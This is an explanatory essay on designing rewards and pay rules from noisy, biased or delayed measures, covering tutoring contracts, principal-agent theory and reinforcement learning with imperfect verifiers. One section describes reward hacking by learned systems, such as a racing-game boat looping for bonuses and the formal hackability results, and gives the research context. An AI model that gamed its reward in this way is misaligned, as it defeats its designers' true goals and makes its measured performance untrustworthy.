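# Designing reward functions from noisy or delayed measures of outcomes

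## What makes an outcome hard to pay for?

A reward rule turns a recorded number into a reward. The reward may be money, as when a school district pays a tutoring firm according to its pupils' test scores, or a training signal, as in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a computer system's behaviour to increase the reward it receives. Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies the first case, and computer scientists who work on reward design study the second. In both cases, whoever sets the rule wants a change in the world but has to reward a number that stands in for it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function that misses part of what its designer values to a contract between people that leaves things out.

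In the basic model, a principal cares about a true outcome, V, and sets a reward rule, w. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a learned policy (behaviour produced by training), chooses actions that the principal cannot fully observe. Those actions, together with luck, produce V. The recorded measure is M = V + error, and the agent receives w(M). The agent chooses actions to raise the expected value of w(M) minus the cost of its effort, and the principal keeps V minus the payment. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) sets out the classical version, in which the principal commits to the payments beforehand and the agent responds to them.

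A tutoring firm might earn $10 for each point a pupil's score rises between tests in September and May. Here V is what the pupil has learned because of the tutoring and still knows when it matters, while M is the difference between the two test scores. School districts sign contracts of this general kind. *Exploring the Potentials of Outcomes-Based Contracting* (Lu, Groom-Thomas and Loeb, 2025) defines them as contracts in which part of the payment depends on success metrics that the buyer has written into the agreement. The Center for Outcomes Based Contracting, which promotes them, counted 46 in 2025, worth $28.0 million, with 42% of that value contingent on outcomes.

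Nobody can observe V directly. WestEd (2026), a research organisation, hoped to estimate the effect of ten tutoring and software programmes under such contracts but got a clean comparison for only four, according to FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?*. One reason was that schools had filled empty tutoring seats with pupils who did not qualify, which spoiled the comparison groups. If trained evaluators cannot estimate V for six of ten programmes, buyers have little choice but to pay on M.

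### Noise, bias, delay and reversal

Noise is random error that averages to zero, as when one pupil sleeps badly before the May test and another guesses well. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it carries the error of both. If each test's error has a standard deviation of 6 points, the gain's error has a standard deviation of about 8.5 (6 × √2). For the average gain of 100 pupils with independent errors, this falls to 0.85. Noise is therefore mostly a problem when few pupils are measured, and it is one reason to tie less pay to a measure.

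The largest early trial of performance contracts took place in 1970–71, when the US Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), a federal anti-poverty agency, hired six firms to teach reading and mathematics in 18 school districts and tied their pay to pupils' gains. The General Accounting Office's 1973 report to Congress, *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, records OEO's warning that results for single districts were less reliable than the combined results, partly because the samples were smaller.

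Bias is error that does not average to zero. If the firm drills its pupils on the test's own questions and every score rises by 5 points without any learning, the average will be 5 points too high whether there are 100 pupils or 10,000. This seems to have happened in Texarkana, Arkansas, in 1969–70, where early reports of success became doubtful once it emerged that the firm was "teaching to the tests". Bias can also make the agent's results look worse than they are. Carpenter (1971) found in *Case Studies in Educational Performance Contracting* that teachers in Norfolk, Virginia, worked on vocabulary and word recognition while the tests emphasised comprehension, and the results disappointed. In the OEO trial, the tests for the youngest pupils could not register anything below a grade level of 0.6, so a first-grader who rose from 0.2 to 0.6 would have shown no gain.

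Bias is a worse problem than noise because an agent can influence it. A firm cannot make its pupils guess luckily, but it can choose what to drill and when to start teaching. GAO pointed out that the OEO firms had nothing to gain from teaching before the first test, since a higher initial score would have reduced their payments. A rule that pays for improvement rewards lowering the first score as much as raising the last one, and a firm that could push the same score down and up repeatedly might collect each time.

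When the true outcome is delayed, payment falls due before it is known. The district may care whether the pupil copes with algebra two years from now, but the firm has to pay its tutors in June. The May score therefore serves as a forecast of how the pupil will do later, as well as a measurement of what the pupil knows now.

Reversal is the loss of a true outcome after someone has measured and rewarded it. Suppose the pupil really could add fractions in May but no longer can the following spring. The May score was correct, but the district paid for a skill the pupil has since lost. *An Evaluation of the Air Tutors Program* (Fong, Chen-Gaddini and Huang, 2026) reports what looks like a reversal. Pupils who received at least 24 hours of mathematics tutoring had shown significant gains on their districts' benchmark tests. On state tests about a year after the tutoring ended, 404 of these pupils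 scored about the same as 1,070 matched pupils who had received none (a difference of −0.012 standard deviations, p = .804).

Fong and her colleagues read this as a gain that did not persist. They may be right, but the tutored pupils had also shown no significant gain on the state tests in the year of the tutoring, so the benchmark may instead have been biased, measuring something narrower than the state tests did. Waiting longer before paying would help the district deal with reversal, but it would not fix a biased benchmark, which would need to be replaced.

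### The shapes of reward rules

The principal's main tool is the shape of w, and a few terms describe most of the options. Netting subtracts losses from gains before the rule computes the reward. A floor is the lowest reward the rule allows, and a cap is the highest. A threshold is a value of the measure at which the reward jumps. Limited liability means that the principal cannot make the agent pay, so the reward is never negative. Deferral means giving the reward later, after more evidence about the outcome has arrived.

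The table applies four rules to the same five pupils, one of whom went backwards.

| Measured gain (points) | Linear: $10 per point | Convex: same, with a floor at $0 | Concave: same, with a cap at $150 | Step: $200 from 15 points up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −$100 | $0 | −$100 | $0 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 20 | $200 | $200 | $150 | $200 |
| 30 | $300 | $300 | $150 | $200 |
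| Total | $500 | $600 | $300 | $400 |

Under a convex rule, each further point earns at least as much as the one before it, and under a concave rule, at most as much. The linear total subtracts the first pupil's loss from the others' gains. The floor applies to each pupil separately, so that loss is no longer subtracted and the firm collects $100 more for the same results.

Real contracts mix the shapes. One OEO firm's contract combined a floor, a threshold, a linear stretch and a cap. The firm earned nothing for a pupil who gained less than 1.5 grade levels in a subject, $82.50 for a gain of exactly 1.5, and $15 for every further tenth of a grade, with a ceiling on the total for all pupils together. Average gains in grades 7 to 9 across the trial ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 of a grade, so a firm paid this way would have earned nothing for a typical pupil. Its money would have come from pupils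 with unusually large gains, some of whom must have got those scores through luck on the test.

Recent tutoring contracts are gentler on the firm. FutureEd's *Outcomes-based Tutoring Contracts Get Results, Save Money* describes one in Duval County, Florida, that pays $800 per pupil regardless of results, plus $530, $700 and $420 as the pupil meets three successive targets. Ector County, Texas, pays $25 per session. The rate rises to at least $27.50 if the pupil improves by more than a year's growth, and falls to $22.50 or $21.25 if a pupil who had made gains slips back past set percentiles. The Ector rule only partly counts losses against gains, and the firm never owes the district anything.

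The shape of the payment rule matters because it determines how noise affects average pay. Suppose a pupil learned nothing, and the test is equally likely to measure the gain as 10 points too high or 10 too low. The linear rule pays $0 on average, but the rule with a floor pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $50. A cap lowers average pay. With the same error, a pupil who truly gained 15 points earns the firm either $150 or $50, for an average of $100, where an exact test would have paid $150. A step rule can raise or lower average pay, depending on whether the pupil's true gain is below or above the threshold.

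### People, firms and learned policies

Outcomes are harder to pay for because people and most firms dislike risk, are impatient, have limited wealth and can quit. An agent that dislikes risk demands higher average pay if payments are noisy, and an impatient one demands more if they come late. An agent with limited wealth cannot pay large penalties, whatever the contract says, and one that can quit will stay only if the whole package is better than its next-best offer. Contract theory treats several of these traits as constraints. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), for example, assumes that the agent may refuse the contract, acts to maximise its own wealth and never has to pay the principal.

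Tutoring shows these traits. Lu and her co-authors interviewed people at seven tutoring providers and heard worries about financial risk, which they thought might be hardest on small firms that can't spread it. Firms also renegotiate. The OEO firms protested after earning on average only a third of the possible maximum on the main tests, $1.1 million out of $3.3 million. OEO then agreed to pay about $845,000 for "lost instructional time", using a formula that scaled up pupils' gains. In GAO's worked example, the formula raised a gain of 0.9 grades to 1.7 and the payment from nothing to $138.75.

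A learned policy has no wealth to lose, no wage demand and no other job to go to. A negative reward costs the designer nothing. The designer also sets the policy's impatience, through the discount factor. The usual training methods aim at average reward, so they rate two policies with the same average as equally good, even if the spread of rewards is very different. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that pay-for-performance cannot readily carry over to AI agents because they lack the self-interest it relies on, and adds that their failures often come from incompetence. The first point holds for money, but a training signal doesn't need self-interest because it selects behaviour directly. Many known failures also come from agents that are quite competent.

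*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, and an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Training tries variations and keeps the ones that score well, so neither system needed to intend a trick. People find exploits too. The same paper mentions universities that rejected their best applicants to look selective. But people usually have to think of an exploit first, and law, custom and professional pride deter some of them from using it.

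### What the theory of reward hacking establishes

Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the true outcome. Skalse and colleagues gave it a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies in a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

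J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another increases expected reward under one function while decreasing it under the other.

Their main result covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose each action with any probability. Over that set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same average reward, or if both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it that way. The same result holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best score.

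This happens because a policy's average reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums have different weights, some trade between actions must raise one without raising the other, provided the agent can trade in small enough amounts.

In the tutoring firm example, overstating the value of drill by a tenth is enough to make the pair hackable. Suppose an hour of teaching adds 3 points to both learning and score, and an hour of drill adds 1 point to learning and 1.1 to score. The firm has ten hours per pupil and uses 5 for teaching and 1 for drill, leaving 4 idle, so learning is V = 16 and score is M = 16.1. If it switches to 4 hours of teaching and 3.8 of drill, leaving 2.2 idle, V falls to 15.8 and M rises to 16.18.

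Yet hackability does no harm in this example, because the firm that maximises M teaches for all ten hours (setting aside its own effort), which also maximises V. If an hour of drill instead added 4 points of score, the firm that maximises M would drill for all ten hours, with M = 40 and V = 10. The theorem classes both cases as hackable. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related complaint that the label does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

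An imperfect measure can also work when there are only a few options. If the firm must choose between ten hours of teaching, ten of drill and none of either, the measure with the 10% error ranks the three options correctly. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, some imperfect but informative reward function is unhackable (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line). Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom alone is safe, because no set of rooms that scores higher is worth less to the owner. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because the attic then outscores the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values twice as much.

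The theorem means that a designer cannot have a formula that ranks behaviour differently from the true outcome and is still safe under any amount of optimisation. It does not show how likely an agent is to find the bad trades or how much harm they do. For that reason, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the unhackability standard too restrictive. They start instead from a base policy, such as ordinary behaviour before anyone optimised the measure. They call a measure reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and they say hacking has occurred if optimising the measure leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

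By this criterion, the firm that starts from 5 hours of teaching, 1 of drill and 4 idle can have a test that looks like a good measure and still leads to hacking. Even when drill adds 4 points of score per hour, scores and learning correlate at about 0.83 across those hours, but maximising the score takes V from 16 to 10, which counts as hacking. With the 10% error, V rises to 30, which does not. This criterion seems the more useful one in practice, and it comes with a remedy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising departures from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. However, how strong the penalty must be depends on the correlation with the true reward, which the designer cannot see.

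Both definitions compare averages, so noise that averages zero under every policy creates no hackable pair by itself when the payment rule is linear. It can create one when payments have a floor. With a floor, a pupil who learned nothing earns the firm $50 on average if scores err by 10 points, and $100 if they err by 20. The firm therefore gains from making scores more erratic, while the district gains nothing.

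## How much should pay depend on a noisy measure?

In the standard model of contract theory, a school district that values a point of learning at $10 does best by paying a tutor a fixed fee plus less than $10 for each measured point. A tutor who dislikes risk wants compensation for the noise in the test, and a higher rate puts more of that noise into the tutor's pay.

### The linear formula

Let the agent's pay be a + bM, where a is a fixed amount and b is the rate. The measure M equals the agent's effort, e, plus noise that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². Effort costs the agent ce²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. A number r describes how much the agent dislikes risk. If the agent's utility is exponential, which means that wealth does not change the agent's attitude to a gamble, risky pay is worth its average minus r/2 times its variance.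 The variance of a + bM is b²s², so the job is worth

a + be − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2

to the agent. The agent works until another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = b/c.

Now choose units so that a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal. The fixed amount only moves money between the two parties, so the principal can set it just high enough for the agent to accept, and keep the rest. The rest is the value of the effort minus its cost and the cost of the risk:

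e − ce²/2 − rb²s²/2 = b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²s²/2.

This is largest where its derivative with respect to b, which is 1/c − b/c − rbs², equals zero. Solving for b gives

b = 1/(1 + rcs²).

The formula is a special case of one that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) derive for many tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. If rcs² = 1, then b = 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples its variance, so rcs² becomes 4 and b falls to 0.2.

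The table applies this to a tutor with one pupil. A point of learning is worth $10 to the district, so the best rate is ten times b. Teaching e points costs the tutor e²/2 dollars. One pupil's measured gain has an error of about 8.5 points, so the variance s² is 72, and setting rs² = 1 gives r = 1/72. A tutor with this level of caution would pay about $16 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $50.

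| Rate per point | Points taught | Value to district | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 | 2 | $20 | $2 | $2 | $16 |
| $5 | 5 | $50 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25 |
| $8 | 8 | $80 | $32 | $32 | $16 |
| $10 | 10 | $100 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

At $10 per point the pupil learns the most, but the costs of effort and risk use up the whole benefit. For a risk-neutral agent (r = 0), the best rate is the full $10 however noisy the test is. A large company with thousands of pupils may be close to risk-neutral. A learned policy trained on average reward is also close, though noise can still slow its learning.

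### Averaging and shrinking

The district can reduce the noise, though it can do little about a tutor's dislike of risk. Averaging n readings with independent errors divides the variance by n. If the district gave four tests in September and four in May, the variance of the pupil's gain would fall from 72 to 18. The best rate would then rise from $5 to $8 and the amount left over from $25 to $40, so the extra tests are worth up to $15 per pupil.

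When some agents have many readings and others have few, the designer can shrink each score towards the group's average. Suppose tutors' true average gains vary around 6 points with a standard deviation of 3, and two tutors each have a measured average gain of 15. One taught 4 pupils and the other taught 100, so the error variances of their averages are 18 and 0.72. The best estimate keeps only a fraction of each tutor's distance from the group average. That fraction is the variance of the true averages, 9, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It is 9/27 for the tutor with 4 pupils, which gives an estimate of 9 points, and 9/9.72 for the tutor with 100, which gives 14.3.

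Without shrinkage, a prize for everyone above 15 points would go mostly to tutors with few pupils. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 4% of tutors with 4 pupils would win it, compared with 0.2% of tutors with 100. Shrinkage also lowers the effective rate where the noise is greatest. If the district pays $6 per shrunken point, the tutor with 4 pupils earns $2 for each raw point. The linear formula also gives a lower rate when scores are noisier, but for a different reason. The shrinkage fraction depends on how much tutors differ, while the best rate depends on how much they dislike effort and risk, so a designer who shrinks the scores still has to choose the rate.

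### When another signal belongs in the contract

The district could also look at more than the pupil's own score. Holmstrom, in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), worked out when a further signal improves a contract. Let x be the measure already in use, y the new signal and a the agent's action. The new signal is worthless exactly when their joint probability splits into two parts,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

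so that the action appears only alongside x. In that case anyone who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. In every other case a contract that uses y can make both parties better off, provided that the signal costs nothing to collect. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

The principle holds even for a very noisy signal because the contract can give the signal a tiny weight. Halving the weight halves the incentive it provides but quarters the cost of its risk, so at some small weight the incentive is worth more than the risk costs. Holmstrom adds that the result does not show how much the signal is worth, and that it may fail if the parties will only consider simple contracts, such as linear ones.

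A signal can be useful even if the agent has no influence over it. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if the machine stops because of a part outside his control than if it stops because of a part he maintains. Likewise, a farm worker should not be blamed when a natural disaster destroys the crop.

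The same reasoning supports comparing tutors with their peers. If everyone's pupils did badly in May, the test was probably hard, so other tutors' results help to identify luck even though they don't measure how hard this tutor worked. Suppose 54 of the 72 units of variance come from luck that all tutors share, and 18 from luck specific to each tutor. Subtracting the average score of many peers leaves a variance of 18, and the best rate rises from $5 to $8. The comparison needs enough peers, because each peer's score also contains individual luck. If only 18 units were shared and the district subtracted a single peer's score, the variance would rise to 108 and the best rate would fall to $4. Paying tutors for outscoring their peers also gives each one a reason to want the others to do badly, which matters if they share pupils or materials.

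Many employers pay for luck. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014) cites studies showing that chief executives' pay follows absolute performance rather than performance relative to other firms, and that boards also do not discount luck that firms share when deciding whether to fire executives. One of those studies found pay for luck strongest in poorly governed firms, which suggests that some of it is a mistake or a favour. But pay that rises with the industry may also keep managers from leaving when a boom brings them better outside offers. And an executive who can choose how much to expose the firm to its industry will choose more carefully if the industry's results affect her pay.

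How to use a signal can also be less obvious than whether to use it. *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2021) gives the example of a manager who earns nothing until profit passes a threshold, with the number of competitors as an extra signal. Having few competitors is a good sign about the manager, who may have driven the others out. But it also makes a given profit easier to earn and so less impressive. The second effect can outweigh the first, and then the contract should lower the threshold when there are many competitors.

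### Limits of the informativeness principle

Holmstrom's proof deals with small changes in effort, but an agent may be tempted by a large one. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, describe a manager who can invest in a sensible project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. A record of his hours in the office would reveal shirking. But if the far-fetched project is what tempts him, he will be in the office anyway, and the record is useless. The three economists prove that, outside of rare coincidences, a signal has value if it helps distinguish the desired action from every alternative. A designer should therefore work out which exploit the agent would choose before adding a signal, because one that detects a different exploit may have no value.

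A more precise measure may also save no money when pay can't be negative. The 2014 paper by Chaigneau and colleagues studies an agent who is indifferent to risk and earns money only for results above a threshold. In a simple example, working raises the average score from 0 to 10, noise is equally likely to add or subtract 6 points, and the agent earns $1 for each point above the threshold.

A more precise test is worth more to the principal when the agent is harder to motivate. If working costs the agent $2, the principal can set the threshold at 12. A worker then scores 16 or 4 and earns $4 or nothing, for an average of $2, while a shirker earns nothing. If a better test cuts the error to 2 points, a worker scores 12 or 8 and would never be paid at that threshold, so the principal has to lower it to 8, and average pay is still $2. If working costs $6, the old test needs a threshold of 2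 and average pay of $8, because shirkers sometimes score above the threshold by luck and the principal has to pay workers enough to make working the better choice. With the better test, the threshold rises to 4 and average pay falls to $6.

Comparing two tests is harder than deciding whether to add one to the other. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) separates what a measure can achieve from what it costs. Suppose a test sorts pupils into pass and fail and gets 20% of them wrong. To make a true pass worth $1 more to the tutor than a true fail, the district has to pay $1.67 more for a recorded pass than for a recorded fail. If the test gets 40% wrong, the district has to pay $5 more. Either test can motivate the same teaching if payments can be large enough. But if the district pays nothing for a recorded fail, each true pass costs it $1.33 on average with the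 better test and $3 with the worse one.

Xia proves that one measure is at least as cheap as another in every problem of this kind exactly when, with payments between zero and a fixed maximum, it can reproduce every pattern of expected reward that the other can. For some pairs, neither measure passes this test against the other, and the better choice depends on the agent's costs and the action the principal wants.

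### Why a straight line?

So far the pay rule has been linear by assumption, but the best rule need not be. In Holmstrom's repairman example it is convex. He also describes a case in which a penalty works perfectly and no linear rule can match it. If the measure equals effort plus luck between 0 and 1, it can fall below the agreed effort only if the agent shirked. A large enough penalty for such results therefore deters shirking without exposing an agent who does the agreed work to any risk.

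*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) defends linear pay. In its model, an agent works continuously over a period, sees the running total and can change effort at any moment. A large bonus for reaching a target would give a tutor who had passed it by March a reason to coast, and one who was hopelessly behind a reason to give up. The principal would prefer steady effort. With exponential utility, past earnings do not change the agent's attitude to risk, so the problem is the same every day and so is the best pay rate. Pay for the whole period is therefore a fixed amount plus that rate times the final total.

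Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the optimality of linear pay in their model partly to the agent's many options, which allow it to exploit a complicated rule. Linear pay is attractive in practice for the same reason, since every point is worth the same amount. But the proof needs several assumptions at once. Edmans and Gabaix's *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts* lists exponential utility, an effort cost that works like a cost in money, normal noise and continuous time. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider the model best suited to pay over a short period, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results accumulate from persistent effort. It fits poorly for a surgeon whose patients' health depends on rare complications years later.

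### What the measure leaves out

In all of this the agent has had one task, and the measure has been right on average. The 1991 paper drops the first assumption. Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with noise, and reasoning, which nothing measures. A unit of either is worth 1 to the district. The teacher enjoys teaching enough to do some of both without a bonus. Let an extra unit of work on one task raise the cost of the next unit of that task by 1, and raise the cost of the next unit of the other task by k. If k = 0 the tasks do not interfere, and if k = 1 they compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate on the test then becomes

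b = (1 − k)/(1 + rs²(1 − k²)).

With rs² = 1, the rate is 0.5 when k = 0, about 0.29 when k = 0.5, and zero when k = 1. At k = 0.5, raising the rate by 0.3 adds 0.4 units of basic skills but removes 0.2 units of reasoning, so the rate should be only 0.5 even if the test of basic skills has no noise. If the tasks help each other, so that k is negative, the rate should be higher than for basic skills alone.

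In an extreme case, it is best to pay no bonus at all. A homeowner could pay a building contractor extra for finishing on time, but any bonus would draw attention away from careful work that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat fee is the best linear contract if the job is worthless without that care and the contractor will take some care for a flat fee. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk. They also suggest splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest for steadier pay.

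Gaming the measure also lowers the best rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can take the place of noise in the model. Suppose the agent can inflate the score by m points at a cost of gm²/2. It will inflate the score until gm = b, which wastes b²/(2g), and the best rate is 1/(1 + c/g). If faking a point costs as much as teaching one (g = c), the best rate is 0.5, whatever the value of r. For large firms, this may be the more important reason to keep rates low, because they can bear the noise but can also afford to learn how to game the measure.

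*Misaligned Agents* (2026) considers a manager who knows beforehand how her choices will affect both the real result and the measure, such as a chief executive who knows which emissions cuts will improve the firm's environmental score. Tying her pay more strongly to the measure makes her act more on what she knows, which helps only if the measure and the result move together.

The evidence for the multitask model is suggestive. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this difference to ownership. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager with a sales bonus might neglect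 it. But franchisees and managers may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that ownership explains the difference in pay.

*Inefficient Incentive Provision in Multitask Jobs* reports contrary evidence from a field experiment in which a restaurant firm paid waiters a bonus for each customer they served, on top of wages and tips. The waiters earned 10% more, partly from higher tips, and the firm's short-run profit rose by at least 49% with no discernible long-run loss. The bonus gave waiters a reason to rush service, but tips may explain why it did so little harm, because customers were already paying for good service. The firm went back to its old contract despite these gains, so the absence of a bonus at other firms does not prove that one would fail there.

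### Agents that can shape their results

A deeper objection to the linear model is that it lets effort change only the average result, not the noise. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021) argue in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* that an executive can also, for example, take larger gambles or nudge a small loss into a small profit. In their model, the agent chooses the whole joint distribution of outcomes and measures, at a cost that rises the further that distribution departs from some starting point. The pay attached to each result then rewards the agent for making that result more likely, so it should depend on what the result is worth to the principal rather than on how strongly it suggests that the agent worked hard.

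An older rule for combining measures in a contract gives more weight to those that are less noisy or respond more to effort. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun show that if the agent controls the whole distribution and the principal's objective is a weighted sum, the contract can use the principal's own weights, whatever the noise. Shareholders who care equally about every dollar of revenue and cost can therefore base pay on net income, which is close to what many firms do. When the principal cannot observe the true outcome, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun recommend basing pay on an unbiased estimate of it from the available records. If the errors are normally distributed, this estimate is a shrunken score like those calculated for the two tutors.

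The argument seems right about executives but only partly right about tutors. Part of a tutor's pay still depends on pupils' luck on the test, which tutors can't control. The designer should ask how much of the variation in the measure the agent controls. Precision matters for the part outside the agent's control, and for the rest it matters more that the measure follows the true outcome.

Studies of real contracts have not settled which model is better. According to Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, a 2003 study by Core, Guay and Verrecchia found that noisier measures carried less relative weight in chief executives' cash pay, as the older rule implies, but more weight in their total pay. Bitler, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) describe the evidence for agency theory's predictions as mixed, citing a 2002 review by Canice Prendergast among others. They also note that firms differ in ways researchers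 can't see, which can hide a real effect.

A weak link between risk and incentives across jobs is therefore poor evidence against the formula, which holds everything except the noise fixed. People who tolerate risk may take the noisier jobs, and they need less compensation for a high rate. In an unpredictable business, an employer may also not know what the worker should do, and so may pay for results instead of giving orders. Either pattern could produce high rates in noisy jobs even if more noise would lower the best rate for any one worker. But the weak link also means a designer cannot infer r or c from existing contracts. The district would have to try more than one rate to find out how tutors respond.

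## What does a noisy reward teach a learning system?

When a policy is trained on noisy rewards, its designer's concern is whether it learns the same behaviour as it would from exact ones. The designer doesn't have to compensate the policy for risk, whereas a risk-averse tutor paid by test results would want extra pay if the test were noisy.

A noisy reward has the same best policy as the true reward if the noise averages zero under every policy. Each policy's average recorded reward then equals its average true reward, however large the noise.

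Noise in the reward slows learning. Suppose one way of answering a question earns 1 point more than another on average, and each recorded reward has an error with a standard deviation of 5. After n trials of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 5√(2/n). Reducing this to half a point takes 200 trials of each, or 800 if the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 10.

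This result fails when the error depends on behaviour, when someone picks the best of many noisy scores, or when extreme errors are common enough to dominate the average.

### A checker that marks answers right or wrong

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a key, or runs its code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer, and g the false-negative rate, the probability that it fails a right one. An answer that is correct with probability p then earns on average

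p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − g)p.

If wrong answers are rewarded with probability f = 0.1 and right answers go unrewarded with probability g = 0.2, honest work that is right with probability p = 0.5 earns 0.45 on average. These errors do not average to zero, since a wrong answer earns an average of 0.1 too much and a right one 0.2 too little. But as long as f + g is less than 1, a higher p still earns more. With these error rates, the average reward rises by 0.7 per unit of p instead of 1.

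Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how this affects group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely. In their model, the push towards right answers is proportional to 1 − f − g. When this is zero, the policy learns nothing, and when it is negative, training drives accuracy down to zero. When it is positive, noise affects how long learning takes but not the policy's final accuracy. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and learning reversed at about the predicted point.

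Real training runs, however, stop long before "eventually". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model in these experiments ended with a score of 20.8 when rewards were exact. When 1 − f − g was 0.3, it ended with 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives. False positives may do more damage because they matter most while the model is still weak. If only 2% of the model's answers are right, wrong answers make up 86% of those passed by a checker with f = 0.1 and g = 0.2.

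Researchers disagree about how much random error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping every reward in up to 15% of answer groups left the best result within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Another team in the review flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the team flipped 30%, even though 1 − f − g was still 0.4.

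*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such tests can understate the harm because some of the supposedly wrong answer keys are right. When its researchers built wrong keys from a model's own mistakes, 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. When every key was actually wrong, the model lost 9.0 points on MATH-500. The loss is real but surprisingly small for a model that never saw a correct key, so part of the usual gain may come from something else, such as learning the expected format.

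### Correcting for known error rates

A designer who knows f and g can try to undo the checker's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Its noise model assumes that the checker passes every wrong answer with the same probability f and fails every right answer with the same probability g.

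The "backward" correction replaces the reward R with (R − f)/(1 − f − g). With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a pass becomes worth 1.29 and a fail −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But dividing by a small number magnifies the noise. The gap between a pass and a fail is 1.43 here, and it would be 10 if f + g were 0.9.

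The "forward" correction requires only g. It multiplies the adjustment that would make an answer more likely by g if the answer passed and by g − 1 if it failed. In the example, these multipliers are 0.2 and −0.8, and they average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, training therefore makes wrong answers less likely without directly adjusting right ones, which moves the policy in the same direction as exact rewards would.

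To estimate g during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of failed answers to a second checker, a small language model called TinyV. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers pass and 700 fail. TinyV checks 70 of the failures and overturns 7, which suggests about 70 false negatives in all, so g is about 70/370, or 0.19. A moving average then smooths the estimate. The method assumes that the first checker never passes a wrong answer and that every answer TinyV overturns was correct. If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate of g will be too high.

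In one set of experiments, the rewards were corrupted with f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, and both corrections recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise. The noise also damaged unrelated skills. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a school science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after uncorrected training, but stayed at about 74% with either correction. When the methods were deliberately given wrong error rates, the backward correction did worse if the rates were too high, while the forward correction's performance hardly changed.

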